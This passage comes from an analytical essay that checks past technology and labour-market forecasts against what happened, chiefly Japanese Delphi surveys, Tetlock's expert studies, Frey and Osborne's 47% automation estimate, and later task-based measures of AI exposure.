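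A bigger problem is the lack of a baseline. Someone with no knowledge of science who wrote "this will happen" beside every topic would also have been right 70 percent of the time. The figure can also understate the respondents' accuracy, because the organisers sometimes included rival technologies that could not all succeed. The respondents' contribution was the dates. The assessors did not compare these with the actual years, since it was often hard to say when something had happened, so there is no typical delay to report.

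The assessments allow an indirect test of the forecast dates. If the dates were informative, topics forecast for after the assessment should have been realised less often than the rest. Between 20 and 30 percent of them had been at least partly realised, compared with about 70 percent of all topics, so the respondents could to some extent tell near developments from distant ones. They could hardly do so in the life sciences. The 1992 survey had 46 life-science topics with dates after 2010, and the assessors judged that 29 of them, or 63 percent, had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009, almost as high a share as the 68 percent for the whole survey.

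Topics that recur from survey to survey show errors in the other direction. In 1977, respondents expected that a practical way to stop cancers from spreading would exist by 1993. In 1982, 1987 and 1992, they put effective measures 15 to 21 years away, and respondents to the ninth survey, completed in 2010, expected them in general clinical use by 2032. The expected date for an integrated traffic control system for large cities slipped from 1983 to 1996 and later to 2003. Yokoo chose these examples because the forecasts had failed, so they cannot show how common such delays are.

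Some forecasts failed because people met the same need in another way. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected that by 2004 an international ISDN network (a digital telephone system) would cover almost every country and car navigation based on fibre-optic gyroscopes would be in wide use. The assessors attributed both failures to the arrival of alternative technology. A less specific forecast, such as one that drivers would have electronic navigation, would have been correct.

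Other evaluations of Delphi studies add little. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi and found that their forecasts had been too optimistic and that many of the contributors were disillusioned with the project. Muehlhauser, in his review for Open Philanthropy, considered a 2011 evaluation by Parente and Anderson-Parente but concluded that it had many of the same limitations as the other retrospective studies he found.

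### Tetlock's experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting includes the baselines that the Delphi evaluations lack. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, one kind of question was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Tetlock compared the experts' estimates with random guessing and with mechanical rules, such as predicting that the latest trend would continue.

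On average, the experts were about as accurate as random guessing and less accurate than simple extrapolation rules. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-informed people from outside it, and experience and qualifications made little difference. How the experts thought mattered more. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". The foxes were more accurate than the hedgehogs, though less accurate than the best statistical models. The hedgehogs did worst on longer-range questions in their own specialities, probably because they knew enough to build a persuasive case for almost anything their theory implied.

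This result is a correlation, because Tetlock measured thinking style with a questionnaire and could not assign it. Foxes may differ from hedgehogs in other ways that affect accuracy. The horizons were also shorter than people often suppose, since only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. According to Open Philanthropy, the published "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years, and accuracy fell less between the short-term and long-term questions than Muehlhauser had assumed from the common claim that expert predictions decline towards chance after five years.

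Tetlock and colleagues partly filled this gap in 2023 with a study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead. They chose things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This is probably because a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that specialists can recognise, such as reactors and enrichment plants, while borders often change after a sudden political collapse.

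The specialists' advantage also depended on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain events had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger, while a nuclear war would have eliminated it. The study covered only two main topics, both about rare events, so it is weak evidence for deciding when to trust specialists on a new technology.

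### Choosing the experts

The National Research Council advises forecasters to choose experts for their demonstrated knowledge of the subject, watch for bias and seek a range of viewpoints. It warns that the best experts may not have the best-known credentials. This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence about how much each part of it improves forecasts ten years or more ahead.

Knowledge of the field seems to help most when the outcome depends on projects that already exist. RAND's space panel agreed closely about the following 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to a firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. Judging by the order of its forecasts, the panel's median date for a crewed Moon landing was between 1968 and 1970, and the landing came in 1969. But the panel also expected a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and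 none of these has happened. The specialists' knowledge of what engineers could build was little help in predicting how long governments would keep paying.

The same forecasts illustrate the danger of asking people with a stake in a technology. Insiders know the plans, but they also have reasons to believe in them. The evidence that this biases their forecasts is indirect. When the automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment, the remedies it found most desirable were also the ones it thought most likely to be adopted. This may be wishful thinking, or it may be a reasonable belief that governments tend to adopt good ideas. A proper test would put the same long-range questions to people with and without a stake, then compare their answers with what happened.

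Past accuracy is the best-tested basis for choosing forecasters, but only over short horizons. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a tournament funded by American intelligence, the top 2 percent of forecasters in one year became "superforecasters" and stayed well ahead in the following years. Open Philanthropy notes that most of those questions had horizons of one to six months. A similar record is hard to build for ten-year forecasts, because it takes about 100 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is right half the time. With 100 questions, the standard error of a success rate is 5 percentage points, half the gap between the two forecasters. Collecting enough results takes a year or two with one-month questions but at least a decade with ten-year questions, and the forecaster may have retired by then.

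There is good evidence for combining judgements, although it too comes from short-term forecasts or from tasks that involved no forecasting. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes a large set of experiments that RAND ran in 1968. Groups estimated almanac-type quantities, using either face-to-face discussion or anonymous feedback. Discussion more often made the group's estimate worse, while anonymous feedback more often improved it. But the participants were mainly students and the answers were already known, so the experiments tested recall and guesswork rather than foresight. Discussion can help in the right conditions. In the Good Judgment Project, teams that exchanged arguments online were more accurate than people working alone.

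A short calculation shows what averaging can and cannot do. Suppose each expert's error has variance *σ*², and any two experts' errors have correlation *ρ* because they read the same journals and share the same hopes. The average of *n* experts then has an error variance of

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If the experts' errors are independent, *ρ* is zero, and 15 experts, about the number who answered each RAND questionnaire, cut the typical error by almost three quarters. If *ρ* is 0.5, 15 experts cut it by only 27 percent, and 1,500 would cut it by 29 percent. Adding people reduces individual mistakes but not shared ones, so a large panel drawn from one profession can be almost as wrong as a small one. This is a good reason to choose experts with different backgrounds.

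Feedback between rounds can make the problem worse, because everyone revises in response to the same summary, so agreement grows even if accuracy doesn't. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared opinions before and after repetition in a later Japanese survey. The answers converged, and the predicted dates for about a fifth of the topics moved later by two or three years. Earlier panels had been optimistic, so the later dates may have been more accurate, but the convergence itself is not evidence that they were.

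The median also hides the forecast of any respondent who sees a breakthrough coming. In 1971, the Japanese respondents expected a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. In the survey published in 1997, the median forecast for cloning livestock this way was 2015. Shortly after the respondents answered, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep.

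## The estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk

In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation by computer-controlled equipment. They judged 70 occupations with a group of experts, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 632 others. This was faster than using a Delphi panel, which can take months to answer a few dozen questions.

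The study behind the 47% estimate is among the most influential exposure studies. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted more than 4,100 academic citations by August 2019 and listed researchers who had applied its scores to other countries, from Finland to Singapore. According to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England adopted the method, and an architect of Finland's basic-income experiment cited the study.

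### From 70 labels to one percentage

Frey and Osborne took their information about jobs from O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation's tasks in words and rates occupations on the same scales, such as manual dexterity and negotiation. They matched these descriptions to employment figures for 2010, which left them with 702 occupations covering 97 percent of American jobs.

They then chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled them by hand, with help from machine-learning researchers and a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read each job description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform the tasks, assuming enough data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought a machine could do every task, and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants were among the 37 that got a 1, while surgeons, clergy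 and waiters were among the 33 that got a 0.

Next, they identified three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work that they thought machines were unlikely to master within a decade or two. They picked nine O*NET variables to represent them:

- **Perception and manipulation**, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence**, the ability to produce ideas that are both new and valuable: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
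- **Social intelligence**, as in bargaining or nursing: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

The 70 labels served as examples for a classifier, an algorithm that learns to sort cases into categories. The classifier gives each occupation a score, *f*, which is high if occupations with similar ratings on the nine variables got a 1. It then converts the score into a probability:

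*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, a classifier in which the effect of one variable can depend on the values of the others. It also calculated probabilities for the 70 occupations that experts had already labelled, and these could differ from the labels. For example, the experts gave waiters a label of 0, but the classifier gave waiters a probability of 0.94.

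In the last step, Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk, those below 0.3 as low-risk, and the rest as medium-risk, then added up the jobs in each group. High-risk occupations held 47 percent of employment, medium-risk ones 19 percent, and low-risk ones 33 percent.

| Step | Judgement or computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and label 70 occupations | Judgement | 37 automatable, 33 not |
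| Choose variables to represent the bottlenecks | Judgement | 9 variables |
| Fit the classifier and apply it to every occupation | Computation | 702 probabilities |
| Set the cut-off for high risk | Judgement | 0.7 |
| Add up jobs above the cut-off | Computation | 47% of employment |

The computation is sound, but it cannot correct wrong labels. Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier scored the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the experts' judgements followed a consistent pattern, but it is not evidence that machines could do the jobs. The test was also easier than the real task, because it used only occupations the experts felt sure about.

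Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, cited waiters as a case where the algorithm had been right and the experts wrong, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain with no waiters, had opened in 2016. One chain shows that some restaurants can manage without waiters, but not that a machine can do everything waiters do. The algorithm's estimate also replaced the experts' contrary judgment on hunters and trappers, giving them a 0.77 probability of automation.

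### Problems with the labels

Coelli and Borland traced most of the study's weaknesses to the labelling. The experts labelled accountants and auditors automatable, although their O*NET tasks include interviewing workers, advising managers and designing accounting systems. The experts also had to assume that the necessary data was available, but collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 skilled non-routine occupations labelled automatable, 12 had average or higher ratings for "getting information".

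Language models now routinely interpret information, which Coelli and Borland doubted AI would take over. But their objection to Frey and Osborne's procedure still holds. Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the experts' opinions, so nobody else could repeat the exercise and expect the same labels.

A more surprising problem is that jobs demanding more dexterity are less safe from automation in Frey and Osborne's results, when they should be safer if perception and manipulation are a bottleneck. The average rating for manual dexterity is 36 in high-risk occupations and 22 in low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland found that the experts' labels had no clear relationship with any of the three dexterity and workspace variables. The experts had labelled sheet metal workers, sewing machine operators and fast-food cooks as automatable, so the labels gave the classifier little basis for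 treating dexterity as a barrier to automation.

The 47 percent figure also depends on the choice of 0.7 as the cut-off for high risk, and it is neither an upper limit nor a best estimate. Coelli and Borland calculate that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64 percent of jobs at high risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 would have put 31 percent at high risk. Any cut-off also treats occupations just above and just below it as completely different. Weighting each occupation's jobs by its probability of automation would avoid this, and Coelli and Borland's figures imply that the total would then be more than half of all jobs.

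Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so Frey and Osborne expected two waves of automation, separated by a "technological plateau" while engineers worked on the bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland think the gap in the middle is more likely a by-product of the method. The experts had sorted clear cases into two groups of similar size, and this type of classifier tends to push other cases towards one group or the other.

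### Was it a forecast?

Many readers took the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses. *Oops* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of American jobs over 20 years. Osborne and Frey had already written that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and had no timetable, because it measured only how many jobs were automatable "from a technological capabilities point of view".

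Frey and Osborne's original wording partly supports them. They wrote in 2013, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and listed factors they had left out, including wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance.

But Frey and Osborne also gave readers reason to treat the estimate as a forecast for the next ten or twenty years. They described high-risk jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", on which "high probability occupations are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". In the introduction, they said they would argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated".

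*Robot-proof* (2019), published by Frey's own institution, the Oxford Martin School, also calls the result "a startling prediction". Seven years after the study appeared, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", although he still distinguished between jobs at risk and jobs that firms will automate.

The 47 percent figure is most fairly read as a forecast of what machines could do within a loose horizon of ten to twenty years, ending between 2023 and 2033. Employment growth therefore does not refute it, but almost nothing else could either. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that one can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only once somebody has computerised it. Each automated occupation therefore supports the forecast, while any that people still do may just need more time. The study gives 702 probabilities, but they cannot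 be given a Brier score because the forecast has no firm date.

Osborne and Frey defended the size of their estimate by pointing out that more than 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. This shift shows that technology can transform nearly half of all jobs, but it took most of a century, so it does not make their timeframe of "a decade or two" more plausible.

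### Employment after the forecast

Employment data can still show whether the automation probabilities rank occupations usefully. Coelli and Borland accepted that Frey and Osborne had not predicted job numbers, and tested only whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly. They compared the probabilities with employment changes in 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving larger occupations more weight.

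High-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent over the five years, compared with 11 percent for the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The full range of probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk category did. Expected growth fell from 13 percent for an occupation with a probability of 0 to about 6 percent for one with a probability of 1, which was statistically significant (p = 0.006), although the correlation was only about −0.15.

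Coelli and Borland then added a baseline, a 2003 classification by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane that sorted jobs by whether they were routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. The idea behind it already had a good record. As Osborne and Frey note, Herbert Simon argued in 1960 that computers would take over routine work that follows explicit rules, and Autor, Levy and Murnane showed that jobs with many routine tasks had declined since 1980.

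The older classification alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation in employment growth, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised this to 8.4 percent. Employment in routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical and sales work, grew by about 1 percent, while employment in the other three categories grew by 11 to 12 percent. With these categories in the regression, the effect of the probabilities shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.35). The conclusion was the same when an index of routine tasks replaced the four categories, or when the comparison started in 2010.

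The probabilities added so little because they largely repeated the older classification of work as routine or non-routine. Frey and Osborne put 81 percent of routine cognitive employment at high risk, but only 12 percent of non-routine cognitive employment. They had argued that the older classification was no longer adequate because machine learning was spreading to non-routine work. If they were right, their probabilities should have been most useful where they differed from that classification.

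Frey and Osborne gave personal care aides a 0.74 probability of automation, even though the job is non-routine manual work. The number of aides instead rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

This test covers only the first five years of a forecast that looked ten to twenty years ahead. Its result is also imprecise. After allowing for the four job categories, the data are compatible with the riskiest occupations growing anywhere from 8 points slower to 3 points faster than the safest. Coelli and Borland found no sign that the scores improved on the baseline, but their test could have missed a modest improvement.

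### The same question in 21 countries

International evidence looks more favourable. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises Georgieff and Milanez's study of 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the other half. Of the six occupations that shrank, five were in the riskier half, and the sixth, sales workers, ranked just outside it.

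This study took its scores from a revision of Frey and Osborne's estimate that used data on individual workers and put only 14 percent of jobs at high risk. But according to Osborne and Frey, the revision's only information about what machines could do came from their own 70 labels. The study's result is therefore some evidence that the labels help predict which jobs will grow slowly.

The OECD result is weaker evidence of foresight because the revised scores appeared in 2018, when most of the period was already over, although they used a survey from 2012. The OECD's summary also gives no comparison with a routine-task baseline, so the scores may have succeeded because they tracked routine work, as Coelli and Borland found in the American data. There were also large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs in the high-risk category, but also the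 second-fastest job growth.

The most important finding for the 47 percent estimate is that employment grew in all 21 countries, and did not grow more slowly in those with more jobs at risk. The OECD suggests that automation may have destroyed some jobs but also raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand. If that is right, nobody can estimate national job losses by adding up the jobs in exposed occupations, even if the scores rank those occupations correctly.

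### The Chicago Fed's comparison

The most recent test extends to 2024, 11 years after the forecast. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with employment changes in 70 American occupations since 2019. On average, employment fell 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose 8 percent in low-risk ones.

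These averages suggest that the scores separated safe occupations from the rest but ranked the high and moderate groups in the wrong order. The pattern is less clear in the individual figures, from which the last two columns of the table are calculated.

| Risk group | Occupations | Average change | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 (58%) |
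| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 (61%) |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 (50%) |

Broady and colleagues gave every occupation the same weight, so the few thousand people who work as models counted as much as the millions of customer service representatives. Employment of models rose by 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk group's average change in employment is about −6 percent, almost the same as the moderate-risk group's. Leaving out another small occupation, prosthodontists (dentists who specialise in replacing teeth), lowers the low-risk group's average from 8 to 5 percent.

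Medians are less sensitive to such outliers, and the low-risk group's median was only four points higher than the high-risk group's. Half of the low-risk occupations shrank, compared with 58 percent of the high-risk ones. This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few occupations it could easily be due to chance.

The choice of occupations also limits the study. Broady and colleagues wanted to study generative AI, so they started with the 40 occupations where Microsoft's Copilot assistant seemed most applicable and the 40 where it seemed least applicable. They could match 70 of these to Frey and Osborne's scores. The sample therefore leaves out 90 percent of the occupations Frey and Osborne scored, including heavy-truck drivers, cashiers and accountants. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period and affected some of the sampled jobs far more than others.

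### Hits and misses

The same data include some of Frey and Osborne's best and worst results.

| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | −47% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 0.84 | −33% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | +28% |
| Gas compressor and pumping station operators | 0.91 | +49% |
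| Models | 0.98 | +131% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.66 | −40% |
| Personal financial advisors | 0.58 | +29% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | −16% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | +26% |

Telemarketers had the highest probability of automation of all 702 occupations and the largest fall in employment of the 70 in the sample, so this prediction looks like a clear success. Most of the other correct predictions are also in clerical work and communication, which the routine-task classification would have picked out as well. Some predictions were apparently correct but for reasons that probably had nothing to do with machines. Employment of roofers' helpers fell by 42 percent, but employment of roofers, whose work Frey and Osborne considered even easier to automate, rose by 5 percent.

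The forecast for industrial truck operators, most of whom drive forklifts, was a more serious miss than the one for models because the occupation is large and Frey and Osborne were very sure about it. The experts had labelled it fully automatable, and Frey and Osborne described forklifts as "imminently automatable". Driverless forklifts exist, so the forecast may have been right about what machines could do. But over the five years to 2024, warehouses and factories hired more drivers.

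Fashion models show how easily a forecast can be right about what technology will be able to do but wrong about employment. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne cited fashion models as a case where their earlier estimates had partly anticipated generative AI, because companies had since begun producing digital models in large numbers. But over the period that Broady and colleagues studied, the number of human models more than doubled and their average pay rose by 124 percent.

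### The bottlenecks in hindsight

The three bottlenecks were Frey and Osborne's main claim about how technology would develop, and they are easier to score than the 47 percent estimate. In 2013, they expected engineers to make gradual progress on perception and manipulation first, with a second wave of automation coming once machines overcame the obstacles to creative and social work. They thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated "in the next decades".

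The predicted order was wrong. Language models and image generators began to perform creative and social tasks within about ten years, while robots still worked poorly in ordinary homes and on building sites. Broady and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as human jokes. In a 2025 study, several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. Such tests measure only a small part of a comedian's or therapist's work, but no program in 2013 came close to these results.

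Software is the clearest case because AI now does so much of the work. Frey and Osborne gave application developers a 4 percent probability of automation. Broady and colleagues report that Spotify's developers mostly review code written by AI, and that Anthropic, an AI company, estimates from its own usage data that nearly 75 percent of programming tasks are automatable. Frey and Osborne partly anticipated this, writing in their 2013 paper that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", which is hard to reconcile with a probability of 4 percent. Their classifier had no variable for programming, and developers scored well on originality, so the estimate did not reflect what Frey and Osborne knew about the field.

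This does not mean that AI has replaced the workers in those occupations. From 2019 to 2024, employment rose by 4 percent for writers and 15 percent for public relations specialists, and fell by only 1 percent for editors. Frey and Osborne rated how likely entire occupations were to be automated, and by that standard their low ratings for these jobs had not yet proved wrong. But the data end in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

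Frey and Osborne reassessed the bottlenecks to automation in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. They accepted that chatbots could do much that had required social intelligence, but argued that relationships built in person and truly original ideas would remain human work. They now expected travel agents to "vanish", along with telemarketers and call-centre operators. Ten years earlier, they had given travel agents a 0.10 probability of being automated.

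They also forecast that the upper limit for language models of the existing type "may not be too far from current models". They doubted that training data could grow much further or that companies would keep increasing their spending on computing so quickly. Frey told the Oxford Martin School that, without major breakthroughs, the bottlenecks from 2013 would continue to limit automation "for the foreseeable future". Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so the two underestimated for a second time how quickly machines would take on cognitive work.

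Frey and Osborne's judgement about physical work has held up better. In 2013, they thought perception and manipulation were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two, and robots still cannot match a person's hands across the range of tasks in a typical home. Coelli and Borland found some evidence in employment data that this limitation protected jobs. From 2013 to 2018, employment grew about six percentage points less in occupations with the lowest demands for perception and manipulation than in those in the middle. But the hand-assigned labels used to train Frey and Osborne's model led it to give high probabilities of automation to some jobs that need these skills, such as roofers (0.90) and cement masons (0.94). Employment in both occupations rose by 5 percent between 2019 and 2024.

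### Left turns in traffic

Frey and Osborne began their argument with a judgement about technology that had proved wrong. In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane, two of the economists behind the routine-task classification, had used driving as an example of work that would be very difficult to computerise. They doubted that anyone could work out the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming cars, because the driver has to take so much into account. Six years later, as Frey and Osborne point out, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

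By 2026, driverless taxis were an ordinary service in several American cities. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Its cars could still fail in unusual situations. In December 2025, for example, a number of them stalled on San Francisco streets during a power cut.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules for driving, but they wrongly assumed that automating it would require written rules. Frey and Osborne criticised this forecast, explaining that engineers had instead collected large amounts of driving data and had computers learn from it. They gave taxi drivers a 0.89 probability of automation, which now looks like a good judgement of what the technology would be able to do.

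Yet Frey and Osborne made much the same mistake about creativity. In 2013 they wrote that the main obstacle was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly" for a program to use them. Language models instead learned from enormous amounts of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so nobody had to define what makes a joke funny. Frey and Osborne had even written that a machine would need a database as rich as human knowledge and a way to measure the results in order to tell subtle jokes. In their 2023 reassessment, they noted that both now existed.

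In both cases, the forecasters understood why existing methods failed but mistook that for a limit on what any method could do. Technical expertise did not prevent the error, since Osborne was a machine-learning researcher. Levy and Murnane's broader classification has lasted much better than their example. Their routine-task categories predicted US employment growth from 2013 to 2018 better than the scores Frey and Osborne designed to improve on them, and using the categories does not require guessing which engineering problem will be solved next.

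## Measures built from tasks instead of whole occupations

Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single probability of automation. Economists soon objected that machines usually take over tasks, and that an occupation can survive losing many of them. A secretary's work, for example, has changed dramatically since computers arrived, but firms still employ secretaries. Several researchers therefore turned to task decomposition, which means splitting a job into tasks, judging each one and adding up the results. The best-known attempt lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk from 47 to 9 percent, though the lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

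### From 47 percent to 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, without making new judgements about machines. They kept Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the cut-off of 70 percent for high risk. They added a survey in which individual workers described their jobs, including how much time they spent selling, working with their hands or influencing other people.

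The survey recorded occupations only in broad categories, so each worker could have belonged to any of several of Frey and Osborne's occupations. Arntz and colleagues gave each American worker the automation probabilities of all the possible occupations, and used a regression to relate these to the worker's tasks and characteristics. They then gave more weight to the probabilities closest to the regression's prediction for that worker, and repeated both steps until the weights stopped changing. They used the final prediction as the worker's risk of automation. This risk was lower in jobs that required more education or cooperation, and higher in jobs with a lot of selling or exchanging information.

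This can shrink the headline figure. Suppose, for example, that accounts clerks have a probability of 0.75 and the survey includes three of them.

| Worker | Tasks | Occupation's score | Worker's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Enters invoices alone all day | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Ben | Enters invoices and settles disputes with suppliers | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Carla | Enters invoices and trains new colleagues | 0.75 | 0.66 |

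All three jobs are at high risk when scored by occupation, but only Ann's is when they are scored by worker. The share at high risk therefore falls from 100 to 33 percent, even though the average risk is still 0.75.

Differences between workers cannot explain the whole fall to 9 percent, because most of Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations had probabilities far above the 0.7 cut-off. They gave bookkeeping clerks 0.98. If the clerks' individual scores still averaged 0.98, at most one clerk in 15 could score below 0.7. The regression must therefore have moved the average scores of entire occupations towards the middle, and Arntz and colleagues did find far fewer very high and very low scores than Frey and Osborne had.

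Some of that movement is probably justified. In another survey, only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks did their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne had given a 0.92 probability of automation, the figure was 4 percent. But a regression's predictions also bunch around the average when the survey answers are poor predictors. If the answers explained nothing, every worker would get the average score, a little over one half, and the share of jobs at high risk would be zero. The low estimate of that share is therefore not evidence that the information about tasks was useful.

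A task-based estimate also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk, as Frey and Osborne's figure did. The later OECD study that put 14 percent of jobs at high risk of automation found that another 32 percent had a probability of automation between 50 and 70 percent, according to an article on the Center for Jobs website. A cut-off of 50 percent would therefore have put 46 percent of jobs at high risk.

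Arntz and colleagues concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, and employment growth up to 2019 supports that conclusion. They based it partly on their estimate that 9 percent of jobs were automatable, and partly on the arguments that firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour. Those three arguments would apply equally well if 47 percent of jobs were automatable.

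### How the main measures work

The oldest widely used measure is the routine-task classification, in which computers replace people in routine work but help them with problem-solving and complex communication. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built it from existing ratings in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, such as how much a job involves direction, control and planning. They did not ask experts which jobs a computer could do.

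*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) compared the text of patents with descriptions of tasks. The method extracts verb-noun pairs from both and measures how much they overlap. If many patents mention sorting products, for example, a job that includes sorting products gets a higher score. Webb used separate sets of patents for robots, software and AI, so each occupation has three scores. The AI patents predate the spread of language models, which may be why office work got a fairly low AI score.

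Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from records of AI progress in applications such as language modelling. They asked about 2,000 online workers how closely each application was related to each ability in O*NET, and added up the answers to get an exposure score for every ability. An occupation's score is a weighted average of these:

exposure = Σ(*w* × *e*) / Σ*w*

Here *e* is the exposure of an ability, and *w* reflects how important and how common that ability is in the occupation. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners score near the top, and dancers near the bottom. By design, the score does not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them.

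In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues instead rated individual tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. A task counts as 1 if the model alone could do this, as 0.5 if it would need additional software, and as 0 otherwise. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which six count as 1 and eight as 0.5, scores (6 + 4)/20 = 0.5. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks, and their ratings mostly agreed. This measure has the clearest definition of the four, but it is based on time saved, so an occupation could score 1 even if a person still had to take part in every task.

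### How little the measures agree

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, compared several measures occupation by occupation. The two AI-focused measures that agreed most were an early version of Felten's and a rubric for machine learning by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but one explained only 8 percent of the variation in the other. The remaining AI-focused measures were uncorrelated. Epoch left out Eloundou's ratings because the data were not public. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) included them in a larger comparison and found that the median pair of measures shared about 7 percent of their variation.

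Even the two most similar AI measures share only 8 percent of their variation, which means a correlation of √0.08, or 0.28. If both measure true exposure equally well and their errors are independent, that correlation equals the share of the variation in true exposure that each one captures. Each would therefore capture only 28 percent of it.

The more charitable explanation is that the measures cover different things, namely patents, abilities and task times. If so, testing only one measure tests only one idea of exposure.

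The AI-focused measures all rate managers and professionals as more exposed than the older measures did. As a forecast of capability, this has held up better than Frey and Osborne's expectation that creative and social work would be safe for longer. Epoch AI checked the measures against early case studies of AI in customer support, translation, software engineering and consulting. Felten's 2021 scores, which predate ChatGPT, rated all of these jobs as highly exposed. Eloundou's ratings also fit the case studies, but that is less impressive because the raters already had GPT-4.

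### Tests on earlier technologies

Only the older measures can be checked against ten or more years of outcomes. Of these, the routine-task measure has the best record. Autor and colleagues found that industries that computerised between 1970 and 1998 moved away from routine work, and that more than half of the resulting shift in demand for workers came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. They were explaining the past, but their categories also worked well as a forecast when Coelli and Borland later tested them.

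Webb also tested his method on the past and found that employment and wages had declined in occupations highly exposed to robots and software. He used the size of those declines to predict the effects of AI. This is a sensible use of base rates, but it assumes that AI will affect exposed jobs as robots and software did. Robots and software were also easier to choose as test cases because their importance was already known.

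In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) used patents since 1850 instead of choosing particular technologies. They had a language model describe the tasks of each census occupation in each decade, then measured each task's exposure by how similar its description was in meaning to the patents of the time. Employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the decade in occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher.

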